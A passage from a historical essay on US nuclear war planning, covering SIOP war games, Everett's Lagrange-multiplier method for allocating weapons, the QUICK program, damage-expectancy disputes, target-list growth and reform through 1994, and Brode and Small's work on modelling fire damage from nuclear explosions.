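For a few months in 1961, it seemed that computers would also be used to test the plan. On 5 December 1960, Power ordered his staff to run SIOP-62 as a war game. The staff planned a hand game, in which two teams would make decisions against each other under a control group, and a computer game, in which a mathematical model would determine events at random. Power wanted to learn how effective the plan was, find changes for later plans and train his planners. The staff worked on the rules through the spring and summer of 1961.

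Early in August the Chief of Naval Operations sent Omaha the results of the Navy's own simulation of SIOP-62. Strategic Air Command's history does not give the findings, only Power's view that they were invalid because the simulation's assumptions were unrealistic. His main complaint was that civilian organizations had taken part and might have learned the weaknesses, tactics and equipment of American forces. Power stopped all of his staff's manual war games and had the information from them destroyed. He also asked the Joint Chiefs to ask other commands to stop any games involving SAC's forces.

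The worry about secrecy was reasonable, since a good simulation of the plan would have been very useful to a Soviet planner. But the Navy was confident that nothing had leaked, and stopping the staff's own games did nothing about the Navy's contractors. When a new joint war-gaming group asked for the material in November, the staff in Omaha replied that none of the material on the American and Soviet plans in the games still existed.

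The Joint Chiefs gave Power only part of what he had asked for. They barred civilian contractors from games of current plans, but let commanders evaluate the parts of a plan that concerned them directly. In November they ruled that the heads of the unified and specified commands and Power's staff would conduct games of the main war plans. Read strictly, this ruling excluded the Navy staff in Washington, which had run the awkward simulation.

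Omaha's own computer study survived in a reduced form that examined only how losses before launch would affect the force, with a third or a half of it on alert. It found that enemy attack was the largest cause of these losses and that more forces on alert meant more weapons delivered. Both results supported a larger alert force, but neither dealt with the number of weapons per target or the length of the target list. In April 1962 the Joint Chiefs ordered a comprehensive game of SIOP-63, under the new rules.

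The Navy's simulation is the clearest case from these years of a computer model used to question the plan. Without its conclusions, nobody can say whether it was right. But the episode shows that an officer whose plan had drawn criticism could stop most further work, and that the permitted games went to the people who wrote and executed the plans.

### A price for every weapon

While these arguments went on, mathematicians were improving the method of assigning weapons. In 1963 the physicist Hugh Everett III, better known for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, published a paper in *Operations Research* on a general method for dividing limited resources among many uses. He wrote that the method had already been used for military and production problems.

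A small example shows the difficulty. A planner has four weapons and two targets, A worth 10 and B worth 4. Each weapon has a 0.5 chance of destroying its target, whatever the others do. On average, n weapons destroy a share 1 − 0.5ⁿ of a target's value. Five divisions are possible:

| Weapons on A | Weapons on B | Value destroyed, B worth 4 | Value destroyed, B worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 9.375 | 9.375 |
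| 3 | 1 | **10.75** | 13.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 10.5 | **15** |
| 1 | 3 | 8.5 | 13.75 |
| 0 | 4 | 3.75 | 9.375 |

The best division is three and one, but it becomes two and two if the planner decides that B is also worth 10. Only the value the planner gives B differs between the two columns, while the weapons, their reliability and the arithmetic are the same.

A planner can try every way of dividing weapons between two targets, but with a thousand targets and many kinds of weapon there are far too many possibilities. Everett's method avoids this search by assigning each weapon a threshold value, called a Lagrange multiplier. The planner takes the targets one at a time and adds a weapon only if the value it would destroy exceeds its threshold.

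Successive weapons on target A add 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, and those on B add 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the planner uses only weapons that add more than 3, just one qualifies, so the cutoff is too high. At a cutoff of 0.6, six qualify, but the planner has only four. At 1.1, exactly four qualify, three on A and one on B.

The proof that this gives the best answer is short. Let x be any allocation, H(x) the value it destroys, C(x) the number of weapons it uses, and λ the price. Suppose x* has the highest "profit", H − λC. Then for every other allocation x

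H(x*) ≥ H(x) + λ (C(x*) − C(x))

If x uses no more weapons than x*, the last term is zero or positive, so H(x*) is at least as large as H(x). No allocation can therefore destroy more value than x* with the same number of weapons or fewer. The argument does not depend on smooth curves, so it works for weapons, which come in whole numbers.

The method sometimes fails to find an answer for a particular stockpile when returns do not shrink steadily, for example if the first few warheads only use up a defender's interceptors. Everett described ways to fill these gaps. He also pointed out that any solution the method does find is a true optimum, a property he called "fail-safe". This guarantee covers only the arithmetic, so if H leaves out fire, or if the planner has overrated target B, the method finds the best allocation for the wrong H.

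A planner can also use the prices to estimate what more weapons would achieve. Everett proved that when two solutions differ only in the amount of one resource, the gain per extra unit lies between their two prices. In the example, going from four weapons at a price of 1.1 to six at 0.6 raises the value destroyed from 10.75 to 12.375, a gain of about 0.81 per extra weapon.

By contrast, a planner who required the same damage everywhere, say 90 percent, would need four weapons on each of the two targets, or eight in all. The last weapon would add 0.25, a twentieth of what the first one added. The planner would have no reason to notice this when working to a fixed requirement, whereas the price method calculates the figure routinely.

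### The QUICK program

The National Military Command System Support Center built Everett's method into a large computer program, the Quick-Reacting General War Gaming System (QUICK), for the Joint Chiefs' Studies, Analysis and Gaming Agency. QUICK was a tool for studies and games. It did not produce the SIOP, which remained the work of the staff in Omaha. QUICK is evidence of what planners' mathematics could do by the 1970s, and its manuals are unusually open about what the program left to people.

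*The NMCSSC Quick-Reacting General War Gaming System (QUICK)* (Hardiman, Sarassas and colleagues, 1972) reprints part of Everett's paper and explains how the program used it. A user supplied the two sides' forces and targets. The program wrote an attack plan for one side, down to bomber routes and refuelling, then one for the other, and a simulator played the two plans against each other. QUICK could run without a pause, but operators generally stopped it after each stage to inspect the output.

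According to the manual, the plan-writing part "does not make judgments about the appropriateness" of the targets or the weapons, and uses what it receives to destroy as much target value as possible.

The database rated targets within each class, such as missile sites or cities, and the user then picked one typical target from each class and stated its value relative to the others. In the manual's example, the database rates Moscow at 80 and Kiev at 60, and two missile sites at 5 and 1. The user values Moscow at 16 and the larger missile site at 10. The program scales everything to a total of 1,000, which gives Moscow 400, Kiev 300 and the missile sites 250 and 50. If the user had rated the larger site equal to Moscow, each would have received about 339. Planners in Omaha had faced the same problem in 1960, when they combined cities and military targets in their OMEGA points. QUICK at least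 recorded the judgment as a number on an input card, so a colleague could find it and try a different one.

To set the prices, the program took the targets in random order and tracked how fast it was using up each group of weapons. It raised the price of groups that were going too fast and lowered the price of those going too slowly. Near the end it froze the prices and added bonuses and penalties to make the allocation match the stockpile. A footnote mentions another small bonus that encourages the use of weapons "with very low marginal value even if the payoff is essentially zero". The programmers had a practical reason for this, since a user who entered 3,000 weapons expected a plan for 3,000, but the result resembles the 1960 ground rule that every available weapon must have a part in the plan.

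QUICK could allow for weapons failing together rather than independently. If better defences than expected would defeat all the bombers, the calculation favoured sending a missile as well. The user had to estimate how much of each risk weapons shared, for instance because they were of the same type or flew from the same region, and by convention entered the largest share that seemed reasonable.

A user could also require a minimum level of damage to particular targets. When no further weapon was worth its price but the damage was still too low, the program multiplied the target's value until another weapon was worth adding. QUICK let the user cap this multiplication. In the small example, with weapons priced at 1.1, the fourth weapon on target B adds only 0.25. To justify it, the program would have to treat B as worth 17.6 instead of 4. A fixed damage requirement therefore implies a value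 for the target, though few people who wrote such requirements would have seen it that way.

The program could report all of this. A later manual from the Defense Communications Agency's Command and Control Technical Center, CCTC (1978), lists optional printouts of the marginal value of the weapons already assigned to a target, the marginal value of further ones, and each weapon's profit and efficiency. Users who requested these printouts could see the diminishing return on a third or fourth weapon.

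### Asking about the last weapon

Some officials did question the damage goals. In June 1964 the Joint Staff reviewed the guidance for SIOP-64, which had raised the damage expectancy to 95 percent for the most urgent nuclear targets. The reviewers conceded that such figures "may not be consistent with economical weight of effort" and asked for more specific instructions, according to the National Security Archive. They were franker about China. The planners wanted to destroy it as a "viable" society, but killing 30 percent of its people, or 212 million, would have taken an "exorbitant" effort because 84 percent lived in the countryside. After the 30 largest cities, the damage from each additional weapon fell quickly. The reviewers suggested attacking 30 cities instead of 50 and half of the industrial floor space instead of 70 percent.

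In this case the shrinking return did lead officials to propose a smaller attack. But the same review considered measuring success against an enemy society mainly by deaths and only secondarily by damage to industry, a change that could make a plan both smaller and deadlier.

Kent, by then a general working for the Pentagon's research chief, led a larger study of the same kind that year on how the United States could best limit the damage from a Soviet attack. The money could be divided among shelters, missile defence, bomber defence, anti-submarine forces, and strikes on Soviet weapons. Kent's team drew a graph for each, with dollars along the bottom and surviving Americans up the side, and measured the slopes with a ruler. The best division was the one where another dollar saved the same number of people in every program. This is Everett's principle, with the slope in place of the price.

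The team found that the country would have to spend $28 billion, including $12.8 billion on missile defence, for 70 percent of the population to survive a given attack. According to its revised figures, the United States would need to spend about two dollars for every dollar the Soviet Union spent to undo the protection, and probably six dollars if 90 percent were to survive. McNamara concluded that the country would probably lose such a race. He remarked that critics would point to the 60 million dead even if the program worked. According to Kent, the goal of limiting damage then disappeared from the Pentagon's main annual strategy paper.

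The study changed U.S. procurement plans much more than it changed the SIOP, which went on giving first priority to Soviet nuclear forces. McNamara could cancel a program by leaving it out of the budget, but to change the SIOP he would have had to rewrite the guidance and check the work of the staff in Omaha.

Kent also had to explain marginal returns to his own service. An Air Force general wanted two warheads for each Soviet missile silo and argued that each had a 0.9 chance of destroying it. Kent replied that this was an argument against the second warhead, which would add only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With a 0.5 chance it would add 0.25, the most a second warhead can add. The general did not accept the point, but General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, did.

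In the mid-to-late 1960s three analysts from McNamara's office visited Omaha and wrote a report attacking the staff's planning factors. They said the 0.90 damage expectancy had no firm basis in policy or mathematics, and recommended forming a group to review the whole process. The Air Force believed the analysts meant to take the SIOP away from Omaha, and asked Kent to find the flaw in their report.

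Kent chose a single item. Near Tallinn, in Estonia, the Soviet Union was building what American intelligence thought might be a missile defence. Omaha had assigned five warheads to each of its 40 sites, 200 in all, and the analysts called this "ridiculous". Kent assumed 15 interceptors per site, each with an 0.8 chance of stopping a warhead, and an American attack of 1,000 warheads. He then calculated how many would get past the defence to other targets:

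| Warheads per site | Warheads that get through to other targets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 520 |
| 1 | 602 |
| 2 | 654 |
| 3 | 684 |
| 4 | 696 |
| 5 | 694 |

Four or five was about right, so the analysts could no longer use this example. The calculation is sound, but it depends heavily on the figure of 15 interceptors per site, which the planners in Omaha had assumed because the intelligence agencies did not know the real number. With five interceptors per site, the same arithmetic shows 840 warheads getting through if none are aimed at the defence, 858 if one is aimed at each site, 859 with two and 847 with three. Two per site would then have been enough, and one almost as good.

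Kent admits that the 0.90 standard had produced roughly the right answer "though perhaps not for entirely compelling reasons". He never defended the standard itself. He also writes in his memoir that planners assigned more than one weapon to an aim point only "in rare instances", but their records contradict this. He had expected the analysts to dispute the figure of 15, but they refused to get into a "numbers game" with him, and the proposal for a review failed.

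## Growth and review of the target list, 1970–1994

After the Air Force defeated the proposal to review the Omaha planning staff's methods, nearly twenty years passed before Pentagon civilians examined the plan closely. In that time, new missiles carried several warheads each, presidents asked for a wider choice of attacks, and the staff found targets for all the new warheads and attack options.

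### Installations, aim points and weapons

The public figures for these years are few, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Installations | Aim points | Weapons | How firm the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 3,729 | 1,060 | 3,267 | Firm: the Joint Chiefs' briefing for Kennedy, though other papers of that year differ slightly |
| 1971 | 6,500 | Still secret | 4,200 | Firm but rounded: a declassified White House study, for the largest option |
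| Undated, late Cold War | "10,000 targets" | Unclear | 10,000 | Weak: a general's round numbers, which may refer to installations or aim points |
| 1991 | Still secret | Still secret | Up to 13,326 | Official, but an upper limit: what the missiles and bombers could carry, not what the plan used |

Between 1961 and 1971 the number of installations in the plan rose by about three-quarters, while the number of weapons rose by less than a third. The most serious gap in the public record is the number of aim points after 1961, which is secret. Without it, nobody outside the government can work out how many weapons each place would have received.

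The arsenal then caught up. In 1970 the Air Force began to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that share a missile but fly to separate targets. The Navy followed in 1971. According to Burr, Raymond Garthoff, a State Department member of the arms control delegation, warned in March 1970 that without a ban the United States would have more than 7,000 such warheads by 1976. GAO reported that by 1991, 1,592 American missiles could carry 7,506 warheads, an average of nearly five each.

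The planning system tied the number of targets to the number of warheads, although more warheads did not have to mean more targets. GAO found that SAC estimated its future force needs by starting with the current plan's target base, adding the threats it expected and removing those it thought would fade. The staff in Omaha then planned how to use whatever forces the commands committed. Defense officials described the link between targets and weapons purchases as indirect, since the war plan mainly allocates existing weapons.

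The journalist Fred Kaplan takes a harsher view in *The Bomb* (2020). According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb*, he describes a SAC office devoted to protecting the funding and development of nuclear weapons. Its officers used the number of targets to justify the money, but the number of weapons in the arsenal determined the number of targets. A former SAC commander told a Senate committee, "I need 10,000 weapons because I have 10,000 targets."

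These two accounts are compatible, because a loop can be indirect. The loop does not explain all the growth, however, because the services had other reasons to want MIRVs. In 1964 the MIT professor Jack Ruina noted that extra warheads would complicate an enemy's missile defence and might be a cheaper way to attack Soviet missile silos.

Better reconnaissance also lengthened the list. The staff compiled its National Target Base by selecting the installations in the Defense Intelligence Agency's inventory that fitted its guidance, so any newly discovered installation that fitted was a candidate. New intelligence could also raise the number of weapons assigned to a target already on the list. GAO reports that the estimated hardness of some Soviet targets changed several times, and that only one of these changes resulted from Soviet construction. The others came from weapons tests, computer models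 and new intelligence.

Suppose that a weapon destroys its target if it lands within 1.5 times its aiming error, and has a 0.8 chance of arriving. By the simple formula for blast damage, its chance of success is about 0.63, and a 90 percent chance of destroying the target requires three weapons. If analysts then decide that the target, which has not changed, is harder than they had thought, so that the weapon must land within a distance equal to its aiming error, the chance falls to 0.40 and the same requirement takes five weapons.

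### The guidance of 1974 and 1980

President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were first briefed on the plan on 27 January 1969, a week after the inauguration. Kissinger came to call it the "horror strategy", and wanted smaller attacks that a President could credibly threaten. He made slow progress. When he visited Omaha in March 1970, SAC's commander reported that the briefers had deliberately not gone into "certain aspects of the SIOP". A Pentagon panel under John Foster, the director of research, did not propose a full set of smaller options until 1972 (National Security Archive, 2005).

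Nixon signed the new policy in January 1974, and in April Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger issued the guidance that put it into effect. The guidance called for plans for major, selected, regional and limited attacks. It also required the ability to destroy the enemy's political and military leadership and the resources the enemy would need to recover after a war. An official explanation reprinted in Air Force Magazine described the new policy as a way to deter small nuclear attacks as well as large ones.

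The limited options still called for large attacks. In 1974 the Joint Chiefs showed Kissinger a plan for responding to a Soviet invasion of Iran, then an American ally. It called for 200 nuclear weapons on military targets in the southern Soviet Union, and Kissinger reportedly screamed, "Are you out of your minds?", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder*. Burr found that the next full war plan, SIOP-5, took effect early in 1976 without any limited strikes.

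The officers had reasons for moving slowly. General John Meyer, SAC's commander in 1973, doubted that the Soviets would regard any attack of more than a few missiles as limited, especially in a crisis. If he was right, a President who ordered a small strike would have provoked a full reply and lost the advantage of striking first. A State Department staff paper warned that the policy might make officials overconfident about controlling a nuclear war. Kissinger called it a good paper but disagreed with much of it.

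President Carter tried again in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59. It required plans for attacks on a broad range of military, industrial and leadership targets, with options for smaller attacks within them and for sparing some targets. Most of the first response to a Soviet nuclear attack was to be aimed at military forces and the means of controlling them. Carter also wanted a reserve of the weapons most likely to survive, able to strike many kinds of target later in a war. William Odom, a military adviser on Carter's staff, had hoped instead for planners who could look at the results of one strike before planning the next. The directive kept the pre-planned options he distrusted, but it also required an ability to plan at short notice. President Reagan's 1981 directive was much the same.

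Each request for more options gave the staff more to plan. A President who wants to be able to strike only tank depots, or only command posts, needs enough of each on the list for a meaningful attack. Planners also followed a rule GAO calls "attack option purity", under which all the targets of one bomber or missile belong to the same option. The rule is sensible because a missile's warheads are launched together. But if a limited option has four targets and each missile carries three warheads, the planner needs two missiles and has two warheads left over, which is a reason to add two targets.

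### How "recovery" became 70 percent

Planners turned the political aim of preventing Soviet recovery into a number. Foster's panel had proposed that if a nuclear war could not be kept small, American forces should "minimize the enemy's residual military power and recovery capability". Kissinger told Nixon that the aim was to keep the Soviet Union from soon becoming a major power again. A country's recovery depends on what happens over years, including whether its people have food, transport and a working government.

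Schlesinger's guidance gave the planners a calculable goal, which was to inflict "moderate damage" on facilities that made up about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese war-supporting economic base.

The 70 percent figure was older than the aim to which Schlesinger applied it. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs had asked for enough weapons to damage 70 percent of the floor space in the largest cities, and the targeting policy in force in 1971 required the destruction of 70 percent of the urban-industrial sector. A White House study completed soon afterwards concluded that American forces could damage 70 percent of the war-supporting economic targets in both countries. The documents do not give Schlesinger's reason for choosing the figure, but he may have kept it because it was familiar and the forces could achieve it.

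A percentage of this kind can fail to measure how long an attack would delay recovery. Suppose a country has 100 plants of equal value, ten of them refineries, and the requirement is to destroy 70 percent. An attack that destroys 70 of the other plants meets the requirement. An attack on the refineries alone destroys only 10 percent, although the country's trucks and tractors would soon stop for lack of fuel. The economists who chose targets in the Second World War would have begun with the refineries. The larger attack might still delay recovery for longer, but the percentages don't show whether it would.

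The guidance also allowed a damage expectancy of up to 90 percent, and higher for some attacks. Combining this with the goal of destroying 70 percent of the economy may have led planners to use more weapons than necessary. Suppose there are 1,000 plants of equal value, each with its own aim point, and each weapon has a 0.6 chance of destroying its target. If the planner selects 700 plants and requires at least a 90 percent chance of destroying each, every plant needs three weapons. That takes 2,100 weapons and destroys 655 plants on average. If the planner instead aims to destroy 70 percent of the whole economy, he can assign one weapon to each plant and a second to 417 of them. That takes 1,417 weapons and destroys 700 plants on average. The public record does not show which way the staff in Omaha interpreted its instructions.

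Officials knew that their measures of damage were a substitute for measuring survival and recovery after a war. A government paper accompanying *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives damage in terms of deaths and of objectives against military, leadership and economic targets. The paper's drafters conceded that survival and recovery would be a more meaningful basis, but that "analytical capabilities have not permitted such analyses". Recovery had by then been an official targeting aim for five years.

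Analysts who did build models of recovery had a different problem, which appears in the title of a chapter in *Strategic Nuclear Targeting* (1986), edited by Desmond Ball and Jeffrey Richelson: why do "recovery models recover so fast"? By the end of the 1970s Carter's officials had given economic recovery targets a lower priority. But coal, steel, aluminium and electric power were still among the types of target that Pentagon officials described to the Senate at about that time, and GAO repeated the list in 1991.

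The 70 percent figure had some merit. It gave a Secretary of Defense a way to check whether the plan obeyed the guidance, and it defined when the task was finished. The instruction to "prevent recovery" set no such limit, so a zealous staff could have used it to justify attacking every factory in the country.

### What the civilians found

Franklin Miller, the director of strategic policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, was among the officials who noticed in the early 1980s that the war plan did not match the presidents' directives. He could do little about it for several years. Some officers in Omaha thought civilians had no need to know details such as how the missiles would be launched during an attack.

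In the mid-1980s Miller assembled a group of analysts and, with the support of Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, obtained targeting data that the Pentagon's civilians had not been allowed to see. Burr writes that when the group compared the plan with the guidance, it found that the staff had created no limited options and that the attacks that supposedly spared cities would have destroyed them. Burr does not explain why these attacks would have destroyed cities, but the most likely reason is that many military targets were in or near them, as General Lemnitzer had told Kennedy in 1961.

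Miller's group wrote new guidance that included a real way to spare cities and a set of limited options, and that changed the rules for the reserve force and for launching under attack. Weinberger signed a new version of the guidance in October 1987. In November 1989, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered a review of the whole targeting process. The review ended in May 1991.

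Gil Klinger, one of Miller's colleagues, made the best-known discovery by counting the weapons aimed within fifty miles of Moscow. There were 689, "many releasing more than a megaton", Kaplan writes in a passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2020) quotes. The estimate for the Moscow area under the early-1960s plans had been about 80.

The circle covers about 7,850 square miles, so the plan had one weapon for every 11 square miles. A one-megaton explosion destroys almost all buildings over roughly 13 square miles. If all the weapons had been that powerful and evenly spread, they could have flattened nearly the whole area, including farms and forests. Some were less powerful and some would have failed, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the scale.

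The plan used so many weapons partly because the planners treated neighbouring targets separately. Miller's group found a factory, the Ministry of Defence and a railway yard in Moscow that were close enough together for one weapon to destroy all three. The planners had written a separate order to destroy each one, and had assigned several weapons to each because the plan required "high confidence" of success.

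Suppose that each of the three targets has a 90 percent requirement and that each weapon has a 0.6 chance of success. The planner responsible for the factory assigns three weapons and records a damage expectancy of 94 percent, and the planners responsible for the ministry and the railway yard do the same. Each record looks reasonable and only slightly exceeds the requirement. But if any weapon that succeeds would destroy all three places, the nine weapons together give a true expectancy of 99.97 percent, and three weapons at a shared aim point would have met all three requirements. A planner could see the excess only by comparing the three records.

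The staff's program for finding the fewest aim points was supposed to prevent this, and according to GAO the staff was still using a computer model for that purpose in 1991. The public accounts do not explain why the model failed to combine the three Moscow targets. The targets may have belonged to different categories or options and so never entered the same calculation. Keeping them apart would have made sense if the President might want to destroy the railway yard and spare the ministry, but he could not have done so with an explosion large enough to destroy both.

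The normal approval process was unlikely to expose the problem. GAO found that near the end of each planning cycle, the staff presented the plan to the Joint Staff and then to the chairman, with a damage expectancy for each option. Miller's office received a summary. A reader of such a summary could see whether an option would do what the guidance required, but not how many weapons from all the options together would land on one city.

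Counting weapons by place in the mid-1980s needed no new mathematics and hardly any computing. James Lowe's card file could already list every plant in an area in 1946. But nobody required the people with the data to produce the count, and others who might have wanted it could not see the data.

Burke, Kistiakowsky and Kaysen had described the excess in 1960 and 1961, and McNamara's analysts had attacked the damage requirements a few years later. Miller's group had better access to the data and a Secretary who backed it long enough to change the plan. Its findings call for some caution, because the figures for Moscow come from Kaplan, who interviewed many of the officials involved, and the target data that would confirm them are still secret. People who reform a plan also have some interest in stressing how bad it was.

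### Redundancy as insurance

Planners had always defended assigning several weapons to one target as insurance against failures and surprise attack, and much of that argument is sound. For a high-priority target, the staff could also assign weapons from different delivery systems, which planners call cross-targeting.

MIRVs made cross-targeting, the assignment of warheads from different missiles to the same target, more important. Suppose a missile has a 0.8 chance of working and each of its warheads, if it arrives, has a 0.7 chance of destroying a silo. Two warheads from the same missile have a 0.8 × (1 − 0.3²) chance of destroying the silo, or about 73 percent. Two warheads from different missiles have a 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.7)² chance, or about 81 percent. Cross-targeting raises the odds without using more warheads because one missile's failure no longer stops both warheads.

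The insurance argument may account for part of the total around Moscow. The public figures do not include the number of aim points inside Klinger's circle. If there were 230, each would have had three weapons, the number that a 90 percent requirement produces in the earlier examples. If a Soviet first strike had destroyed nine-tenths of the force, only about 69 weapons would have arrived, and most of the aim points would have escaped. Moscow also had missile defences, with 64 launchers in 1970 and a treaty limit of 100 later in the decade. These can explain only a little of the total, because even if 100 interceptors had each stopped a warhead, nearly 600 weapons would have been left.

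But a planner who assigns spare weapons as insurance decides how many to assign. The three neighbouring targets in Moscow had many spare weapons by accident, because nobody had decided that one small district needed nine weapons or more. If the Soviet attack never came, or came late, most of the spares would have worked and exploded over places already in ruins, killing people in the surrounding districts and adding fallout wherever they burst near the ground. The case for spare weapons is much weaker for a railway yard than for missile silos and bomber bases, where a single surviving missile or bomber could destroy an American city.

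### General Butler and the cuts

In 1990 General Lee Butler was the Joint Staff's director of strategic plans and policy, responsible for passing targeting guidance to Omaha. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Uncommon Cause*, a review of his memoirs, he was astonished to find that the plan did not reflect the presidents' guidance or fit NATO's nuclear plan. Butler writes that in a very large number of cases, American and allied pilots would have risked their lives to "strike targets already destroyed by U.S. strategic missiles".

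The dates are a little uncertain. Burr, citing the same memoirs, credits Miller's group with resolving this conflict in the 1980s. Pentagon officials also told GAO that they had eliminated the overlaps with the European command's plan several years before 1991. Butler may have been describing a problem that others had already begun to solve. Either way, two headquarters had covered the same targets and each had met its own requirement, as planners had done for Moscow within a single plan.

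*General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* blames some of this on the secrecy around nuclear matters, which it calls "virtually impenetrable". Butler took command of SAC in 1991. In June 1992 a new joint organization, U.S. Strategic Command, replaced SAC, and Butler served as its first commander until 1994. He tried to curb what he called the plan's "grotesque excesses" by shortening the target lists. The National Security Archive cautioned in 2004 that, because of classification, it was still unclear whether his reforms had taken hold.

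Reductions in weapons are easier to document than reductions in targets. The Arms Control Association, in a review of Kaplan's book, credits Miller and his colleagues with deep cuts in the number of strategic weapons and says the first effective effort to trim the plan came in the Reagan years. The strategic arms treaty of July 1991 was to limit the United States to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. SAC completed its last force study, Phoenix, the same year. Strategic Command followed it with the Sun City study of 1993, which largely determined the outcome of the Pentagon's 1994 review of nuclear forces, according to the Nautilus Institute. The officers who wrote the war plan thus still strongly influenced decisions about how many weapons it needed.

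It is difficult to say how much of this resulted from anyone's reading of the target list. The Warsaw Pact collapsed during the review, and GAO learned that the new guidance took account of events in Eastern Europe. Hundreds of targets in Poland, Hungary and their neighbours would probably have come off the list even if nobody had found a duplicate in Moscow. Miller's earlier work at least shows that officials had begun to question the plan before the Soviet threat receded.

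GAO reported in a 2012 update that the American stockpile had fallen from 19,008 weapons in 1991 to 5,113 in 2009. Officials told the auditors that the number and categories of targets had also changed significantly, but that the process for turning guidance into a plan had hardly changed since 1991. The plan therefore shrank mainly because the instructions and the enemy had changed and there were fewer weapons. GAO asked to see the guidance and the war plan, but the Department of Defense gave it briefings instead.

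## The attempt to add fire damage, 1979–2026

While Miller's group in Washington worked on the target list, a few physicists took up the other half of the calculation, the damage each weapon does. Planners had counted only blast since the early 1950s, and in 1979 they could still cite official support for that choice. That year Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that researchers had studied mass fire intensely but that there was still "no basis for estimating its probability".

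Much of that research had come from civil defence. Chandler, Storey and Tangren (1963), in *Prediction of fire spread following nuclear explosions*, studied nearly 2,000 fires and interviewed some 30 fire-control staff to estimate how fast and how far fires would spread after an attack. The Nautilus Institute's catalogue of Harold Brode's papers lists several computer models of fire spread written for the Office of Civil Defense, and summaries of the yearly meetings at which the contractors compared results. This work was meant to help protect American cities, not to predict whether a Soviet target such as a steelworks would burn.

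Early in 1980 Brode and Richard Small, a colleague at the contractor Pacific-Sierra Research, reviewed the physics of large urban fires under a 1979 civil defence contract. That March they also proposed a fire research program to the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that studied the effects of nuclear weapons. The agency funded their work for more than a decade.

### How a mass fire forms

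A nuclear explosion gives off its heat in two pulses. For a one-megaton weapon, the first lasts about a tenth of a second. The second lasts about ten seconds and carries some 99 percent of the energy, mostly as visible and infrared light, according to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The light shines through windows and sets fire to curtains, bedding and upholstered furniture.

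The blast wave arrives seconds later. It may blow out many of these first flames, but it also starts more fires by breaking gas lines, overturning stoves and damaging wiring.

When enough buildings burn at once, the fires heat the air over a whole district, and it rises as a single column. Air rushes in along the ground from every side to replace it. These winds can reach hurricane strength. They supply the fire with oxygen and keep it from spreading outward, and it consumes nearly everything inside it that can burn. The 1943 Hamburg fire peaked after two or three hours and lasted five or six.

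Fire researchers call this a firestorm and distinguish it from a conflagration, in which the wind drives a moving front. People can often walk away from a conflagration, but few escape a firestorm. The distinction is not always clear. The Office of Technology Assessment listed Tokyo's wartime fire as a firestorm, but the National Academies list it as a conflagration.

Lynn Eden's article *City on Fire* gives the best-known modern example, a hypothetical 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. In a passage Burr quotes, Eden writes that within tens of minutes a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles and "extinguish all life and destroy almost everything else". She adds that for days the streets would be too hot even for tracked vehicles, and that debris buried under collapsed buildings could burst into flames months later when someone uncovered it.

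The Pentagon puts the radius of severe blast damage from one megaton at slightly more than two miles. This scales down to about 1.4 miles for 300 kilotons, which gives an area of about six square miles, so the fire Eden describes would burn six to ten times the area of severe blast damage.

### Why fire outgrows blast

The radius at which a blast wave has a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield. The reach of heat would grow with the square root if air were perfectly transparent. Brode and Small, in *Fire in Targeting Urban/Industrial Areas*, used a formula that also allows for haze. Rearranged, it is

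S² = k × (W / Q) × (1 + βS/V) × e^(−αS/V)

S is the distance from the explosion, W is the yield, and Q is the heat needed to start a fire that destroys the building. V is the visibility, α and β describe how air absorbs and scatters light, and k is a constant. The last two factors together give the share of the heat that gets through the air. They depend on S, so a user has to find S by trial and error.

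For one megaton, Brode and Small assumed that a building has even odds of burning down where it receives 22 calories per square centimetre. The odds are 10 percent at 11 calories and 90 percent at 33. A smaller weapon delivers its heat faster and needs less of it, so they used 16 calories for 50 kilotons. With 12-mile visibility, and with 35 percent of the energy leaving as heat, the formula gives these distances:

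| | 50 kilotons | 1 megaton | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast of 3 pounds per square inch | 1.8 miles | 5 miles | 2.7 times |
| Even odds of burning, from heat alone | 1.7 miles | 5.6 miles | 3.2 times |

A pressure of 3 pounds per square inch knocks down concrete-block walls but leaves most wooden houses standing. The smaller weapon's fire stops just inside the line where the blast reaches that pressure, while the larger weapon's fire extends beyond it. Haze and the higher ignition threshold keep the fire's radius from growing by the 4.5 times that the square-root rule alone would give, and the actual growth is considerably smaller. For 300 kilotons, a threshold of 20 calories per square centimeter gives a radius of about 3.5 miles, close to the lower end of Eden's range.

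Weather also affects the distance. Brode and Small found that raising the visibility from 3 miles to 48 only doubles it. Light reflected from snow or from clouds above the explosion can add as much as 30 percent. Clouds below the explosion that absorb three-quarters of the heat halve the distance.

### The Brode and Small method

After heat, Brode and Small estimated the chance that the blast would start a fire, using another contractor's figures for different types of building and contents. Paper mills, refineries and chemical plants were obvious fire risks. Brode and Small cited a power station in Hiroshima whose massive building survived the blast but whose interior burned out. The planners' method would have counted it as a target that the weapon had failed to destroy.

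They then combined the chances of a building catching fire from the heat and from the blast as independent events, and doubled the result to allow for fire spreading to neighbouring buildings. If the chance is 0.2 from the heat and 0.3 from the blast, the combined chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, and doubling it gives 0.88.

The doubling was a rule of thumb, and they said so. It also does much of the work in the example. If spread adds only a quarter, the chance is 0.55 instead of 0.88. They dealt with this by setting cautious, middle and generous values for each of nine factors. Some of the values for one megaton were these:

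| Assumption | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat needed for even odds of burning (calories per square centimetre) | 31 | 22 | 17 |
| Effect of clouds and snow on the heat received | × 0.25 | × 1.33 | × 2.4 |
| Effect of fire spread on the share of buildings burning | × 1.25 | × 2 | × 3 |
| Share of heat-started fires that civil defence prevents, at 2 pounds per square inch | 33% | 25% | 15% |

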